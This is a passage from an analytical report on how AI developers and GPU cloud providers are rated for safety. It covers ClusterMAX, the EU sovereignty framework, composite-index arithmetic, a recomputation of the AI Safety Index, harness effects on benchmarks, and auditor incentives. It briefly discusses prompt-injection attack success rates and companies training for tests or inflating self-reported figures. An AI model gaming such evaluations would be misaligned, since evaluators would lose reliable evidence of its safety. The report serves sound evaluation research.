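Providers also knew the criteria before they were tested. For version 2.0, SemiAnalysis sent its list on August 6, 2025, to every provider it had a working relationship with, and finished testing on September 15. Nanos and colleagues believe many providers delayed handing over their clusters while they rushed to meet the criteria. Some tried to install a standard scheduling program for the first time about a week before the test, while others patched critical security flaws they had just learned about from SemiAnalysis. The patches made customers safer if the providers applied them everywhere. SemiAnalysis penalised long delays and used the interviews to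 check which services customers actually had.

SemiAnalysis' *How the ClusterMAX™ Rating System works* describes a system in which raters judge each provider against its peers, so a Gold medal doesn't represent a fixed level of security. If every provider isolated its customers poorly, some could still get Gold. A provider without a basic security certificate can be rated Underperforming, which sets a partial minimum standard. But when SemiAnalysis tested Microsoft's Azure for version 3.0, Azure held a Gold medal from the previous round and was running an Nvidia driver older than the recommended minimum.

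Relative ratings are also hard to compare over time. The number of medals fell from 37 in version 2.0 to 19 in version 3.0, and Nanos and colleagues say they raised their standards. Azure dropped to Silver, and the neocloud Crusoe fell from Gold to Bronze. A Crusoe customer can't tell from the change of tier whether the service got worse, stayed the same while rivals improved, or was judged more strictly.

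### How much of ClusterMAX is about security

Each tier reflects ten criteria, which fall into roughly five groups:

| Main concern | Criteria | Example from the version 2.0 list |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Security | An outside auditor has certified the company's processes |
| Keeping the service running | Reliability; monitoring | A promise of 99.9% uptime for servers |
| Speed and convenience | Lifecycle; orchestration; storage; networking | It is easy to create a cluster |
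| Cost and supply | Pricing; availability | A low price per GPU-hour |
| Business relationships | Partnerships | Investment from AMD or Nvidia |

Lifecycle means joining, expanding and leaving a service, and orchestration is the software that assigns work to machines.

The list sent out in August 2025 has about 57 main items, and four of them come under security: certificates, rules for selling in other countries, network separation between customers, and software updates. A broader definition of security could include another four from other categories, such as control over which users can open which files. The list gives no weights, so the count doesn't show how much security affects a tier. Most of the items clearly concern whether customers can get their work done quickly and cheaply. Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* (2025) quotes SemiAnalysis's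 aim of evaluating the features that "most GPU renters care about". Those renters have little reason to care whether a provider checks the identity of its other customers.

Convenience and security can also conflict. GMO Cloud, a Japanese provider, had disabled two standard commands for its users, presumably for security. *GMO Cloud*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, complained that this broke their scripts and described the security as strict enough to change the experience of using the service. GMO received a Silver rating, and although the review doesn't quantify how much the strictness lowered it, a provider that reads the review might well loosen its controls.

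The security part has grown since then. The *ClusterMAX™ Criteria Guide* from vCluster, which sells software for separating customers, lists detailed requirements for network keys, timely patching and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. In 2026 SemiAnalysis moved from checking whether software was up to date to running full security audits. It gave providers 90 days to fix what it found, and Nanos and colleagues report that none missed the deadline. When a provider ignored them or argued, they told its customers and investors.

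These repairs are the best evidence that ClusterMAX makes anyone safer, and the audits did more to bring them about than the medals did. The providers learned about a specific flaw from someone who had demonstrated it and would come back to check whether it was fixed. The private reports that did little for Wisconsin's hospitals gave them much less.

### Medals in advertising

Providers advertise their tiers. In September 2026 CoreWeave announced that it was the only provider to have earned Platinum three times running, which was true, although Nebius had just joined it in the top tier. The announcement praised CoreWeave's performance, reliability and scalability but didn't mention security. It also included a compliment from Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's founder and head. Verda said that it was honoured to have kept its Bronze. Fluidstack called its 2025 Gold medal an "accreditation", a word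 that suggests a fixed standard. By the next round Fluidstack was listed as Unavailable. That listing doesn't judge quality, but it does mean that buyers could learn little about Fluidstack's current service from the Gold medal.

A higher tier is probably worth money to a provider. Austin (2026) claims in *The Sell Math* that Silver clusters rent for 33% more than Bronze ones. That figure comes from the website of a vendor, Hedgehog, which sells networking software to cloud companies, and better clusters might rent for more even without a rating. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX™ Quotes* includes endorsements from infrastructure executives at OpenAI and Meta, two of the largest buyers. According to MLOps Community's *GPU Cloud*, Patel would eventually like highly rated providers to get better loan terms as well.

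Other companies sell providers help with raising their ranking. vCluster promises to bring a provider to a "Gold-capable state in weeks" and advertises that one of the security criteria names its product: "vCluster or similar isolation beyond container-based only". The provider on whose system the testers ran code in a second account was using vCluster, but it had an old version and had set it up in a way that the product's instructions warn against. An assessor who checked only whether the provider had vCluster would have passed it.

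The commercial ties are harder to judge. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) state in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* that no client's payments to SemiAnalysis depend on the ratings. The firm sells research and consulting to the industry it rates, so its clients could include rated companies. SemiAnalysis' *Legal Notice* also invites enquiries about licences and partnerships, but none of this shows that any company has paid for a rating.

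The partnerships criterion gives credit for investment from AMD or Nvidia, so these chip makers can improve a provider's rating by buying part of it. The criterion also covers Exemplar Cloud, a label that Nvidia gives to providers. PaleBlueDot AI (2026) earned the label by running six AI training jobs at more than 98% of Nvidia's reference speed, above the required 95%. The test measures performance and does not cover whether customers can read each other's files.

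### The European Commission's framework

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework*, published in October 2025, deals with a different danger, which is that a foreign government or company could cut off a European public body or get at its data. The Commission wrote it for a tender worth up to €180 million over six years, to supply cloud services to EU institutions. It has eight objectives:

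| Objective | Weight | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% | Where the hardware and software come from |
| Strategic | 15% | Who owns and controls the provider |
| Operational | 15% | Whether Europeans could keep the service running alone |
| Technology | 15% | Open standards and access to the software |
| Legal and jurisdictional | 10% | Which countries' laws apply |
| Data and AI | 10% | Who controls the data, encryption keys and AI models |
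| Security and compliance | 10% | Certificates, monitoring, patches and breach reports |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% | Energy use and other resources |

For each objective, evaluators place the bidder on one of five assurance levels. At level 0, companies outside the EU have exclusive control. At level 1, EU law formally applies but is hard to enforce. At level 2, EU law is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. At level 3, those outside the EU have only marginal control. At level 4, control is completely European and there are no critical foreign dependencies.

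The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. The surviving bids then get a sovereignty score, which counts towards the quality marks in the tender:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{weight}_i \times \frac{\text{points earned}_i}{\text{maximum points}_i}$$

A bidder that clears every minimum, earns half the points for security and gets full marks elsewhere scores 95%. If it earned half the points for supply chain instead, it would score 90%. Above the minimum, a weakness in security therefore lowers the score half as much as an equal weakness in supply chain. That weighting may be reasonable for a sovereignty score, but it would be strange for a safety score, since a wholly European provider could have a faulty dashboard key like the one SemiAnalysis found.

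There is some overlap. If only the customer holds the encryption keys, the provider's staff will find it much harder to read a stored model, whichever country they work in. The minimum levels are useful too, because a bid that fails on security can't make up for it with strong marks elsewhere. ClusterMAX's relative tiers don't give a buyer this guarantee, except against the few faults that put a provider in Underperforming.

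### Indicators for the missing duties

A rater who cared mainly about safety would need indicators for each of the things a provider controls. Most of them are not hard to think of, though some would be expensive to collect:

| What the provider controls | Possible indicator | Place in the ClusterMAX 2.0 list |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation between customers | Testers open two accounts and try to get from one into the other | Network separation only; the 2026 audits went further |
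| Network security | Days between the release of a critical patch and its installation on every machine | Patching process |
| Physical security | Unannounced inspections of data centres | General security certificates |
| Stored models | Whether the provider's staff can read a customer's disks, and what they wipe between customers | No direct item |
| Who the customers are | Share of large customers whose identity and owners the provider has verified | None |
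| Incident reporting | Days between finding a breach and telling the customers affected | Notice of software flaws, not of breaches |
| Reliability | Outages over a full year, as recorded by customers | Uptime promises and short tests |

The biggest gap is in knowing the customer. None of ClusterMAX's list, Nvidia's label and the Commission's framework measures whether a provider verifies who rents its machines, investigates suspicious use or reports it to the authorities. The Commission does count breach reports, but its framework protects the buyer and barely covers what the provider's other customers are doing.

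Such an indicator would be hard to measure. A rater could apply for large amounts of computing power under a false identity and see which providers accept, but it would need the providers' agreement in advance and perhaps legal cover. Resale makes this harder. Nanos, Nishball and Patel complain in *Vast.ai* that buyers on that GPU marketplace generally learn only the location of the company that owns the machines. The owner may know just as little about the buyer, so a rater should count a reseller as a verified customer only if it passes on the names of its own customers.

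A developer that keeps the provider's staff out of the machines it rents protects its model from theft, but also hides from the provider what it is training. Providers can still see who pays, how many chips each customer rents and how hard the chips are working. A rater could fairly hold providers responsible for noticing these things without asking them to read their customers' files.

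## Turning indicators into a grade or a rank

A rater who has examined Brackwater's email assistant might record a leak rate of 8%, a patching delay of 12 days, a 40-page safety framework and an expert's opinion of the company's board. The rater must convert these to a common scale before adding them up. The rater must then decide how much weight to give each one, whether a strength can make up for a weakness, how to treat missing data, and where to set the grade boundaries. Any of these decisions can change how companies rank, even if the evidence about them stays the same.

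### Putting indicators on one scale

The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It deals with ranking countries, but its methods work for companies too.

The simplest method is to replace each figure with its rank, which loses the size of the gaps between figures. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a failure rate of 2.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%. Argon and Carbon rank one place apart, as would two models with failure rates of 30% and 80% if no other model fell between them.

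Min-max scaling keeps the gaps. For an indicator where lower is better, the formula is:

$$x' = \frac{x_{\max} - x}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Suppose Brackwater's model fails 10% of the time. With 2.3% as the best result and 94.3% as the worst, it scores 0.92. If Nvidia withdrew Nemotron and the next-worst model failed 20% of the time, Brackwater's score would drop to 0.56, although its model hadn't changed. A rater can avoid this by fixing both ends of the scale beforehand. If 0% always earns 1 and 100% always earns 0, Brackwater scores 0.90 regardless of which other models are in the table.

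Letter grades are a third option. The Future of Life Institute uses the American university scale, on which A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and so on, with 0.3 added for a plus and subtracted for a minus. Adjacent grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, except at the bottom, where the scale drops from 0.7 for a D- to 0 for an F. An F therefore covers a wider range than any other grade, which matters for the institute's table.

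### What a weight does

Most ratings then take a weighted average:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Here $x_i$ is the result on indicator or domain $i$ and $w_i$ is its weight. The OECD points out that the weights in an average determine how much of a gain on one indicator offsets a loss on another, although people tend to read them as measures of importance. The AI Safety Index gives each of its six domains a weight of one sixth, so a company that rises from D to B in information sharing gains 0.33 overall, exactly offsetting a fall from C to F in existential safety. Someone could believe that the two domains matter equally and still reject that trade-off.

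Equal weights are also a choice, and the OECD warns that they can disguise the lack of any basis for choosing. They have odd effects when indicators are grouped. In the AI Safety Index, three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. Weighting the indicators equally within each domain would give whistleblowing an eighth of the overall score, more than all five outcome indicators combined. Perhaps whistleblowing deserves that much weight, but the figure comes from the number of indicators under each heading.

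A rater can set the weights by giving each expert, say, 100 points to divide among the indicators. The OECD thinks this works for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to compare more than that at once. The institute has 37 indicators, but its largest domain has only 10, so it could run the exercise one domain at a time.

### Averages and minimum rules

An average lets a company buy its way out of a failure with good results elsewhere. A minimum rule doesn't. The company passes only if

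$$x_i \ge m_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $m_i$ is the lowest acceptable result in domain $i$. There is also a compromise, the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together instead of adding them. It punishes a single low result more than an ordinary average does, and a single zero brings the whole score to zero.

The choice between a minimum overall grade and a minimum in every domain makes a large difference in the AI Safety Index. Six of the nine companies have an overall grade of D- or better, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass a rule against an F in any domain, because the other six all failed existential safety. A minimum of D+ in every domain would also exclude Google DeepMind, and a minimum of C- would exclude all nine. Meta ranks fourth with an overall D+, so a buyer who looks only at the overall grade might not notice that it failed on preparing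 for extreme risks.

Under a minimum rule, the worst result determines the overall result, even if it comes from the domain with the weakest evidence. The rule also gives a company no reason to improve once it has passed. Many schemes therefore combine the two approaches, as the European Commission does in its cloud framework.

American hospital ratings recently moved in this direction. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme, gives hospitals one to five stars based on five groups of measures. Some hospitals were getting five stars with safety results in the bottom quarter. CMS (2026) now caps such hospitals at four stars. Mondaq reports that on 2024 data the cap would have lowered 14 of 2,847 hospitals. A stricter rule, due in 2027 or later, takes a star off hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety, and would have lowered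 459. So the cap mostly fixes an embarrassment at the top of the table, while the later rule makes safety count for hospitals of almost every grade. (TechTarget notes that hospitals with one star have none to lose.)

### Filling in the blanks

Both hospital rules apply only to hospitals for which CMS has at least three safety measures. This protects small hospitals from being judged on too little data, but it also means that a hospital with only two safety measures can keep its five stars even if its results on both are terrible.

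AI developers leave many more blanks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" on governance at Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral. Others pointed out that no cases of retaliation against whistleblowers had been reported either. All three companies got an F.

A rater can treat a blank as zero, leave it out and average the rest, or fill it with an estimate. Z.ai has no governance grade. Its published domain letters average 0.57 if the rater counts governance as zero, 0.68 if they leave it out, and 0.75 if they fill it with the average governance grade of the other eight companies, about 1.09.

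Leaving blanks out of the score rewards a company for hiding its worst results, and filling them with an average gives it credit for what its competitors disclosed. Counting them as zero treats a missing answer as proof of bad practice, which is sometimes unfair. Zero still seems best when the rater asked a clear question that the company could easily have answered. When the rater never asked, or the company had a legal reason not to reply, the table should show a blank.

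### Recomputing the 2026 index

The institute averages twice. It first averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains:

$$S_c = \frac{1}{6} \sum_{d=1}^{6} \frac{1}{R_d} \sum_{r=1}^{R_d} g_{cdr}$$

Here $g_{cdr}$ is the grade that reviewer $r$ gave company $c$ in domain $d$, and $R_d$ is the number of reviewers who graded that domain. Not every reviewer graded every domain.

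The institute publishes overall scores to two decimal places but gives the domain results only as letters. Anyone can convert those letters back into numbers and average them. Z.ai's are F, C-, D-, F, F and D, which gives (0 + 1.7 + 0.7 + 0 + 0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.57. Alibaba Cloud has the same letters except for a D- in governance, so its average is 0.68.

| Company | Published score | Published grade | Recomputed from domain letters | Grade if rounded to the nearest letter | Lowest domain grade |
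|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 | F | F |

Every recomputed score is lower than the published one, and Alibaba Cloud moves ahead of Z.ai. The cause is almost certainly rounding. The published grades are consistent with rounding down, which turns 0.65 into an F although it is much closer to a D-. An F in a domain can then represent any score from 0 to just under 0.7, and Z.ai has three Fs while Alibaba Cloud has two. For Z.ai's published score of 0.88 to be right, its scores in those three domains must add up to at least 0.95, so some reviewers evidently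 gave it passing grades in domains that it failed overall.

The institute's own calculation is better because it uses the full grades. But it puts Z.ai ahead by only 0.01, and a reader who has only the domain letters would conclude that Alibaba Cloud was ahead.

Rounding down also accounts for some of the headlines. The institute reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and that none had scored above a C+. Both statements would be false if the same scores were rounded to the nearest letter. Six of the nine companies would move up a grade, only Mistral would fail, and Anthropic would have a B-.

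A small change in score can change a company's grade. OpenAI scored 2.31, a C+, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Seven months later it scored 2.28, a C, and the table marked the drop with a downward arrow, although one sentence of the full report still calls it a C+. Between the two editions, the institute added two indicators, two reviewers left and one joined. Any of these changes could account for the 0.03 difference.

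With a cut-off, such margins determine who gets the business. A buyer who required a D- would exclude xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, with xAI missing by 0.05. If three reviewers had graded a domain, one of them could have closed that gap by giving xAI a D there instead of an F. A buyer who required a B- would exclude all nine companies, but Anthropic would miss by only 0.04, so a slightly more lenient panel would have left the buyer with one eligible supplier. Moving the cut-off after seeing the scores would invite favouritism. It is safer to announce in advance that the buyer will re-examine any company within, say, 0.1 of the cut-off.

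### Expert discretion and secret grades

Each of the institute's reviewers decides how much each indicator counts within a domain, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. SaferAI instead uses a fixed rubric. GovAI's rubric is in between, with 21 indicators to explain its broad criteria.

Discretion is useful because companies do things that nobody foresaw when writing the rubric. Brackwater's promise to withdraw its assistant once 60% of attacks succeed might earn points under a rubric, but an expert would see through it. Confidentiality helps reviewers to be frank, since many work in universities and may want access to the companies' models, or jobs at the companies for their students. The American officials who had to defend in person every bad grade they gave a contractor soon stopped giving bad grades.

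On the other hand, outsiders can't tell what a grade means. Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if its models became too dangerous, and one reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between the two editions. The rise may be justified, since reviewers also thought its framework was the most detailed and credited its plans for outside review. But the published material doesn't show whether, or by how much, dropping the commitment lowered the grade, so a company can't find out whether such commitments affect its own.

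The Future of Life Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts use their judgement and keeping grades consistent. It could ease this with little extra work by asking reviewers to state their weights before they see the evidence and explain any departure from them, and by publishing the lowest, middle and highest grade in each domain without names. With only a few reviewers per domain, insiders might guess who gave the lowest grade, but knowing whether the panel agreed seems worth that risk.

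### Absolute and relative grades

An absolute grade compares a company with a fixed standard, and a relative grade compares it with other companies. The institute gives its reviewers absolute standards, so even the highest-graded company can get a C+. ClusterMAX's medals for compute providers are relative.

A company's rank can improve while its score falls. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth place to sixth even though its score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, because the scores of xAI and DeepSeek fell further. A press release could truthfully announce that Alibaba Cloud had climbed two places in a leading safety index.

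Relative grades are easier to give, because raters can often tell which of two companies is more careful without knowing how careful a company ought to be. They suit a buyer who has to choose among the available bidders, but they are a poor basis for exclusion. A rule that excludes the bottom quarter will always exclude some companies, however safe the industry becomes, and will admit the other three quarters even if every company is dangerous. The hospital star cap has this flaw, since it applies to hospitals in the bottom quarter for safety.

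Absolute standards can drift, though. Reviewers may come to expect more as the technology gets more dangerous, and a new panel may interpret "adequate" differently. Changing the indicators also shifts the standard. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in 2025. The researchers had added new indicators and rated companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. To measure a real trend, a rater has to score some of the same companies under both the old and new criteria.

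### The same test under different conditions

A test result also depends on how the tester runs the test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same benchmark on the same day.

The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It measures ability rather than safety, but the problem is the same. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation ran the model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of losing them.

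Reasoning effort also differs between the two headline figures, but it explains very little of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 98.6% in OpenAI's. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI argues that testers should use the settings its customers get. The argument is sound for a buyer who will use OpenAI's own service, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it.

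Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though only the second figure came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it published the comparison too. In the standard harness, Astra's lead is about 55 points rather than 92. That is still a huge improvement, but an error that large could easily reverse the order of two companies with closer scores.

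ARC Prize now reports both results with labels. A safety rater should do the same, and should choose test conditions to suit the purpose. A rater comparing models should test them all with the same set-up, while a rater judging how much harm a model could do should use the set-up in which it performs best, because a determined attacker will use that set-up too.

Attack success rates also depend on the number of attempts. In Gray Swan's prompt injection figures, a model counts as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks works. If 2% of attacks on Brackwater's assistant succeed, and each attack is independent, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is $1 - 0.98^{15}$, or about 26%. Brackwater could advertise its 2% beside a competitor's 26% even if the two products were equally vulnerable.

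### What to print beside a score

A score with two decimal places looks more exact than it is, so a table should show how much the score might have differed with another panel. Suppose seven reviewers grade all six domains, and their grades in a domain typically differ from the average by 0.6, or about two letter steps. If their disagreements are independent, the standard error of the overall score is $0.6/\sqrt{42}$, or about 0.09. This is larger than the gap between xAI's score and a D-, or between Anthropic's score and a B-.

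The true uncertainty is probably greater, because a harsh reviewer tends to be harsh in every domain. When the same people grade two companies, their harshness lowers both scores and has little effect on the comparison. But it can push a company below a fixed cut-off, so a buyer who uses scores to exclude suppliers needs to allow a wider margin for error than a reader who only wants to know which company ranked first.

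The table should also show what evidence was missing, how the rater treated it, and how much each company's place depends on the weights. Readers can test that dependence in the AI Safety Index by leaving out one domain at a time and averaging the remaining letter grades. The top four places never change, but leaving out current harms lifts xAI above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. A school choosing a chatbot might give current harms more weight. If they counted for 40% of the score and the other five domains shared the rest equally, Alibaba Cloud would narrowly overtake Meta.

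For the middle of the table, the extra columns might look like this:

| Company | Published score | Gaps in the evidence | Place when one domain is left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.32 | Some thresholds undisclosed | 4th |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Little evidence on governance | 5th to 7th |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | No survey response | 5th or 6th |
| xAI | 0.65 | No survey response; no tests of whether its models can do AI research | 5th to 7th |

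A column for the spread of reviewers' grades belongs here as well, but only the institute has the figures to fill it in.

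## Checking the evidence behind a score

Suppose a rater asks Brackwater how often hidden instructions get past its email assistant. Brackwater answers 2%, but the true figure is 8%. The rater has to find out whether the answer is true, because better weights or a wider margin around the cut-off won't fix the error. Most of the people who know the true figure work for Brackwater.

### What a company can do to the evidence

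The table runs roughly from the evidence that a company can shape most easily to the evidence that it can shape least.

| Source | What the company can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Its own statements | Choose the subject, wording and timing | Laws against false statements, where they exist |
| Survey answers | Answer vaguely or not at all | The rater chooses the questions |
| Internal documents | Choose which to hand over, or write new ones for the rater | Dates, and the staff who were supposed to use them |
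| Customer reports | Recommend its happiest customers | The rater can find others |
| Tests by outsiders | Train for the test, or supply a better version than it sells | Secret test items and anonymous purchases |
| Inspections | Tidy up beforehand | Unannounced visits |
| Incident records kept by others | Settle complaints quietly | Courts, regulators and victims have their own files |

Suppliers' self-reported figures are especially easy to inflate, as American nursing homes have shown. But the reliability of evidence also depends on how the rater collects it. SemiAnalysis sent cloud providers its criteria weeks before testing them, which gave them time to patch their machines. It would have learned more about the service ordinary customers get if it had rented the machines under another name. An incident log that Brackwater keeps is also self-reported. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence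 Safety Measures Act*, which became law in 2026, addresses this problem by requiring developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours and by giving the public a way to report them too.

Evidence that a company can't shape often covers less than the company's own documents. A court file describes past harm that led to a lawsuit. An outside tester can attack the assistant but can't see whether the machines that trained it are secure. So the rater still needs the company's documents, and can check some of them against evidence the company doesn't control. If Brackwater says that a person approves every file the assistant sends out, the rater can ask for last month's approvals and compare them with the hospital's own record of outgoing mail. A large buyer can also send inspectors, as the Italian utility Acea did with its contractors.

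The AI Safety Index depends heavily on the first two rows. The Future of Life Institute admits that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and must assume that their official reports are truthful, which it calls "a significant limitation given the high stakes involved". In 2026 it began asking companies about their ties to the outsiders who test their models, including whether they pay the testers and whether the testers depend on their business. These questions are useful, but the answers are also self-reported.

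### Surveys and silence

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's 2026 survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, xAI for the first time since the first edition. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. Not replying may have contributed to the drop, but the reviewers also criticized the company for many other reasons.

When a rater gives no points for undisclosed information, a company can raise its score by publishing more. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the clearest example. As Wan and colleagues recount, its first edition relied on what companies had already published, and the average score was 37 out of 100. For the second edition, seven months later, the researchers required companies to submit reports, and the average rose to 58. Much of the rise came from companies disclosing previously unpublished information, on an average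 of 16.6 indicators each. Several gained points by explaining that they did not use human labour to create training data, which had presumably been true before they disclosed it.

Companies that stop preparing their own reports lose widely varying numbers of points. Neither Mistral nor Anthropic prepared one for the 2025 edition, yet Mistral's score fell by 37 points and Anthropic's by only 5. Meta did prepare a report and still lost 29. The indicators had also changed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of not preparing a report, but a company that already publishes a lot will probably lose fewer points by not preparing one.

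Raters penalise companies for not disclosing information because they can't force companies to answer, and ignoring the gaps would reward companies for hiding bad results. The threat of a low score also pushes companies to disclose more, and the information they released in 2024 is useful to outsiders even if no company changed how it worked.

A rater can reduce the reward for paperwork by asking companies for records of what they did rather than for their policies. A company can write a whistleblowing policy in an afternoon, but dated records of its last three complaints and their outcomes are harder to produce. A small company may have had no complaints, however.

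The rater can also check a sample of the answers. Suppose Brackwater answers 35 questions and lies in five of them. A checker with access to the company picks seven answers at random. The chance that all seven are true is

$$\frac{\binom{30}{7}}{\binom{35}{7}} \approx 0.30$$

so the checker has about a 70% chance of finding at least one lie after checking only a fifth of the answers. If Brackwater lies just once, the chance falls to 20%. That may still be enough if the penalty for a proven lie is much larger than the points it would have gained.

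### When the rated company picks and pays

Few raters can get that kind of access, so schemes often rely on an auditor, an outside firm that examines the company from within and reports what it finds. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

Nobody needs to offer a bribe for this to go wrong. If Brackwater can choose among five auditors, it will prefer one with a reputation for being understanding, and the other four will notice. An auditor gains from a false report when

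$$G > pL$$

where $G$ is the business that the report brings in, $p$ is the chance that someone exposes it, and $L$ is what the auditor would then lose. Taking the choice of auditor away from the company lowers $G$. Checking the auditor's work raises $p$. Paying auditors well raises $L$, because they have more to lose if they are struck off. An experiment in India tried all of these together.

### The Gujarat experiment

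Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits. The auditors visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The rules look strict. An auditing team must renew its certificate every two years, an auditing firm can serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who files a false report can lose the right to work.

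But the factories hired and paid the auditors. Under the old system, factories paid about $480 on average for a report, though one could cost as little as $200 to $300. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about $800, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half to enter a new system for two years, while the others went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

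- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose figures came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

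Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, the auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit, with 73% of readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. In the repeat measurements, only 19% of readings fell in that range, and 59% were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 56% of the repeat readings met the standard, and the auditors' figure was 29 percentage points higher.

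The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. For airborne particles, auditors still placed 39% of readings just below the limit, against 14% in the repeat measurements. Fifteen of the 34 auditing firms worked under both systems in the second year. Comparisons within these firms showed that they reported more violations in factories assigned to them than in factories that hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

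About six months after the final audits, surveyors found that factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the difference was in water pollution. Part of the difference came from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced it to 0.11. The researchers argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those factories also had poor records and high readings on other measurements.

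Although pollution fell, the share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The worst polluters had cleaned up, but factories slightly over the limit had not. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator mostly punished extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

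The experiment also gives raters reason to be suspicious of companies that disclose nothing. In each year, between 26% and 36% of factories in each group filed no audit report. Among those that did file, the fall in pollution was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The researchers take this as a sign that especially dirty factories were avoiding audits under the old system.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported figures rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that it helped, but the bonus began at the same time for every factory in the new system. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate in factories under the old system after someone had recently checked their work elsewhere. The changes probably depend on one another. Without checks,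 auditors would mostly have kept the higher pay as profit, and with checks alone, they would still have competed for clients by being known as lenient.

The reform cost roughly $1,300 per factory, and the researchers tentatively put the benefits at $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short for collusion to appear between the auditors and the people who repeat their measurements. Even so, this is among the strongest evidence available on auditing. The study covers one industry in one state, but auditors face the same temptation wherever the company being audited hires them.

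### Credit ratings

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. Bond issuers often pay for their own ratings, so the agency has a reason to be generous. Many people blamed this arrangement after the 2008 financial crisis.

There is some evidence that fees from issuers inflate ratings. According to Duflo and colleagues, Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap was larger when the issuer-paid agency appeared to have more business at stake, as one would expect if the fees had inflated its ratings.

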